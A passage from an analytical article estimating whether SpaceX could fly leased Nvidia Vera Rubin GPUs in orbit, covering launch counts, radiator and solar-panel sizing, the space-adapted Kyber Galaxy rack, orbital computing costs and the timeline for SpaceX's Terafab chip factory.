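If each satellite carries one 72-GPU system, as the announced design suggests, SpaceX would need about 6,800 satellites to fly everything in the lease. The computer alone weighs about half a tonne. Suppose the whole satellite weighs two tonnes, which is probably too little, and that Starship carries its intended load of about 100 tonnes. The number of flights would then be:

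6,800 satellites × 2 tonnes ÷ 100 tonnes per flight = 136 flights

By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. Launching the leased chips would use nearly a full year's allowance, leaving almost nothing for SpaceX's new Starlink satellites. SpaceX is years away from flying that often, and the leased chips would equip only 0.7% of a million satellites.

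SpaceX's long-term goal is to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year. The company said in its listing prospectus that this would take "thousands of launches per year".

### Why SpaceX can't fly a ground rack

A Vera Rubin rack gives off about 220 kilowatts of heat. On the ground, liquid carries the heat from the chips to equipment that releases it into the air. A satellite can also pump liquid past its chips, but with no air outside, it has to radiate the heat into space as infrared light, which requires a large surface.

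The size of that surface follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the heat a surface radiates at a given temperature. For a good radiator at 60°C, or 333 kelvin:

0.9 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 333⁴ ≈ 630 watts per square metre

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre. One rack would need about 175 square metres of panel, and more in practice because sunlight and the Earth also warm the panel.

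The solar panels would have to be even larger. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. If the cells convert a quarter of that, one rack needs about 650 square metres of panels, or a strip 70 metres long and just over 9 metres wide. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the size of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 metres, which is about right for one rack.

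Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin rack for space. The new version, called Kyber Galaxy, is a third of the size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). It has the usual 72 Rubin GPUs, but reports differ on the number of Vera CPUs. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) gives 36, the same as on the ground, while *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 32.

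Faisal describes the other changes. The system has to tolerate radiation and recover from errors, because cosmic rays can flip a stored 0 to a 1. Nvidia also removed the cables and chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum, since the gas could settle on sensitive parts. These changes affect the whole machine, so SpaceX couldn't launch a rack from Memphis as it is.

Even if the satellites work, orbit may be a poor place for expensive GPUs. In the four cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 50% more to over three times as much as computing on the ground. SpaceX could reduce that cost with cheaper launches, and it would avoid the power shortage holding back its ground sites. But a GPU that fails in orbit would be hard to replace, and SpaceX would still have to pay Apollo's lessor for it.

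### Terafab and how long SpaceX will need Nvidia

SpaceX does not intend to depend on Nvidia's chips in orbit forever. When Musk presented Terafab in March 2026, he described one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots, and a more powerful kind built to withstand conditions in space.

On the October call, SpaceX said it expected Terafab to reach volume production in 2028. That would be very fast, and a delay into 2029 or later seems likely. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Terafab at 100 million square feet, about 150 times the size of the data building that Southaven approved in September.

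Even if Terafab opens on time, SpaceX will need Nvidia for almost everything it installs in 2027 and probably for most of 2028, since new chip factories usually start with low output and many defective chips. It may need Nvidia for longer on the ground than in orbit, because neither chip Musk described is an obvious replacement for a Vera Rubin rack in a training cluster, though SpaceX could design another. It will also pay rent on the leased Nvidia chips until 2032, whatever Terafab produces.

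Terafab makes it even less likely that SpaceX is stockpiling these GPUs for a future fleet. If the factory works, SpaceX will have its own space chips by the time it can launch thousands of satellites. If it doesn't, SpaceX can buy newer chips from Nvidia. The leased chips will be about eight years old by the FCC's deadline for 100,000 satellites, and a newer chip would do far more computing for the same weight and sunlight.

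### How many of the leased chips could still fly

The published terms don't explicitly forbid SpaceX from launching leased equipment, and SpaceX chooses which data centres the equipment goes to. Ten test satellites would use 720 GPUs, about 0.15% of the roughly 490,000 in the middle estimate. A hundred satellites, far more than SpaceX has announced for 2027, would use about 1.5%.

SpaceX has little reason to use leased chips even for its first ten orbital systems. At $7.5 million each, the middle price for a ground rack, ten systems would cost $75 million. The flight version may cost several times as much, but SpaceX spent $16.44 billion on AI in the third quarter alone and could easily buy them outright. The lessor would probably prefer that too, because it owns the leased chips and could not repossess them from orbit.

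The lease may nevertheless include some hardware designed for satellites. Musk wants to use SpaceX's simplified Vera Rubin rack on the ground too, so if it is ready in time, some of the leased racks could be of that design and still be used only in Texas.
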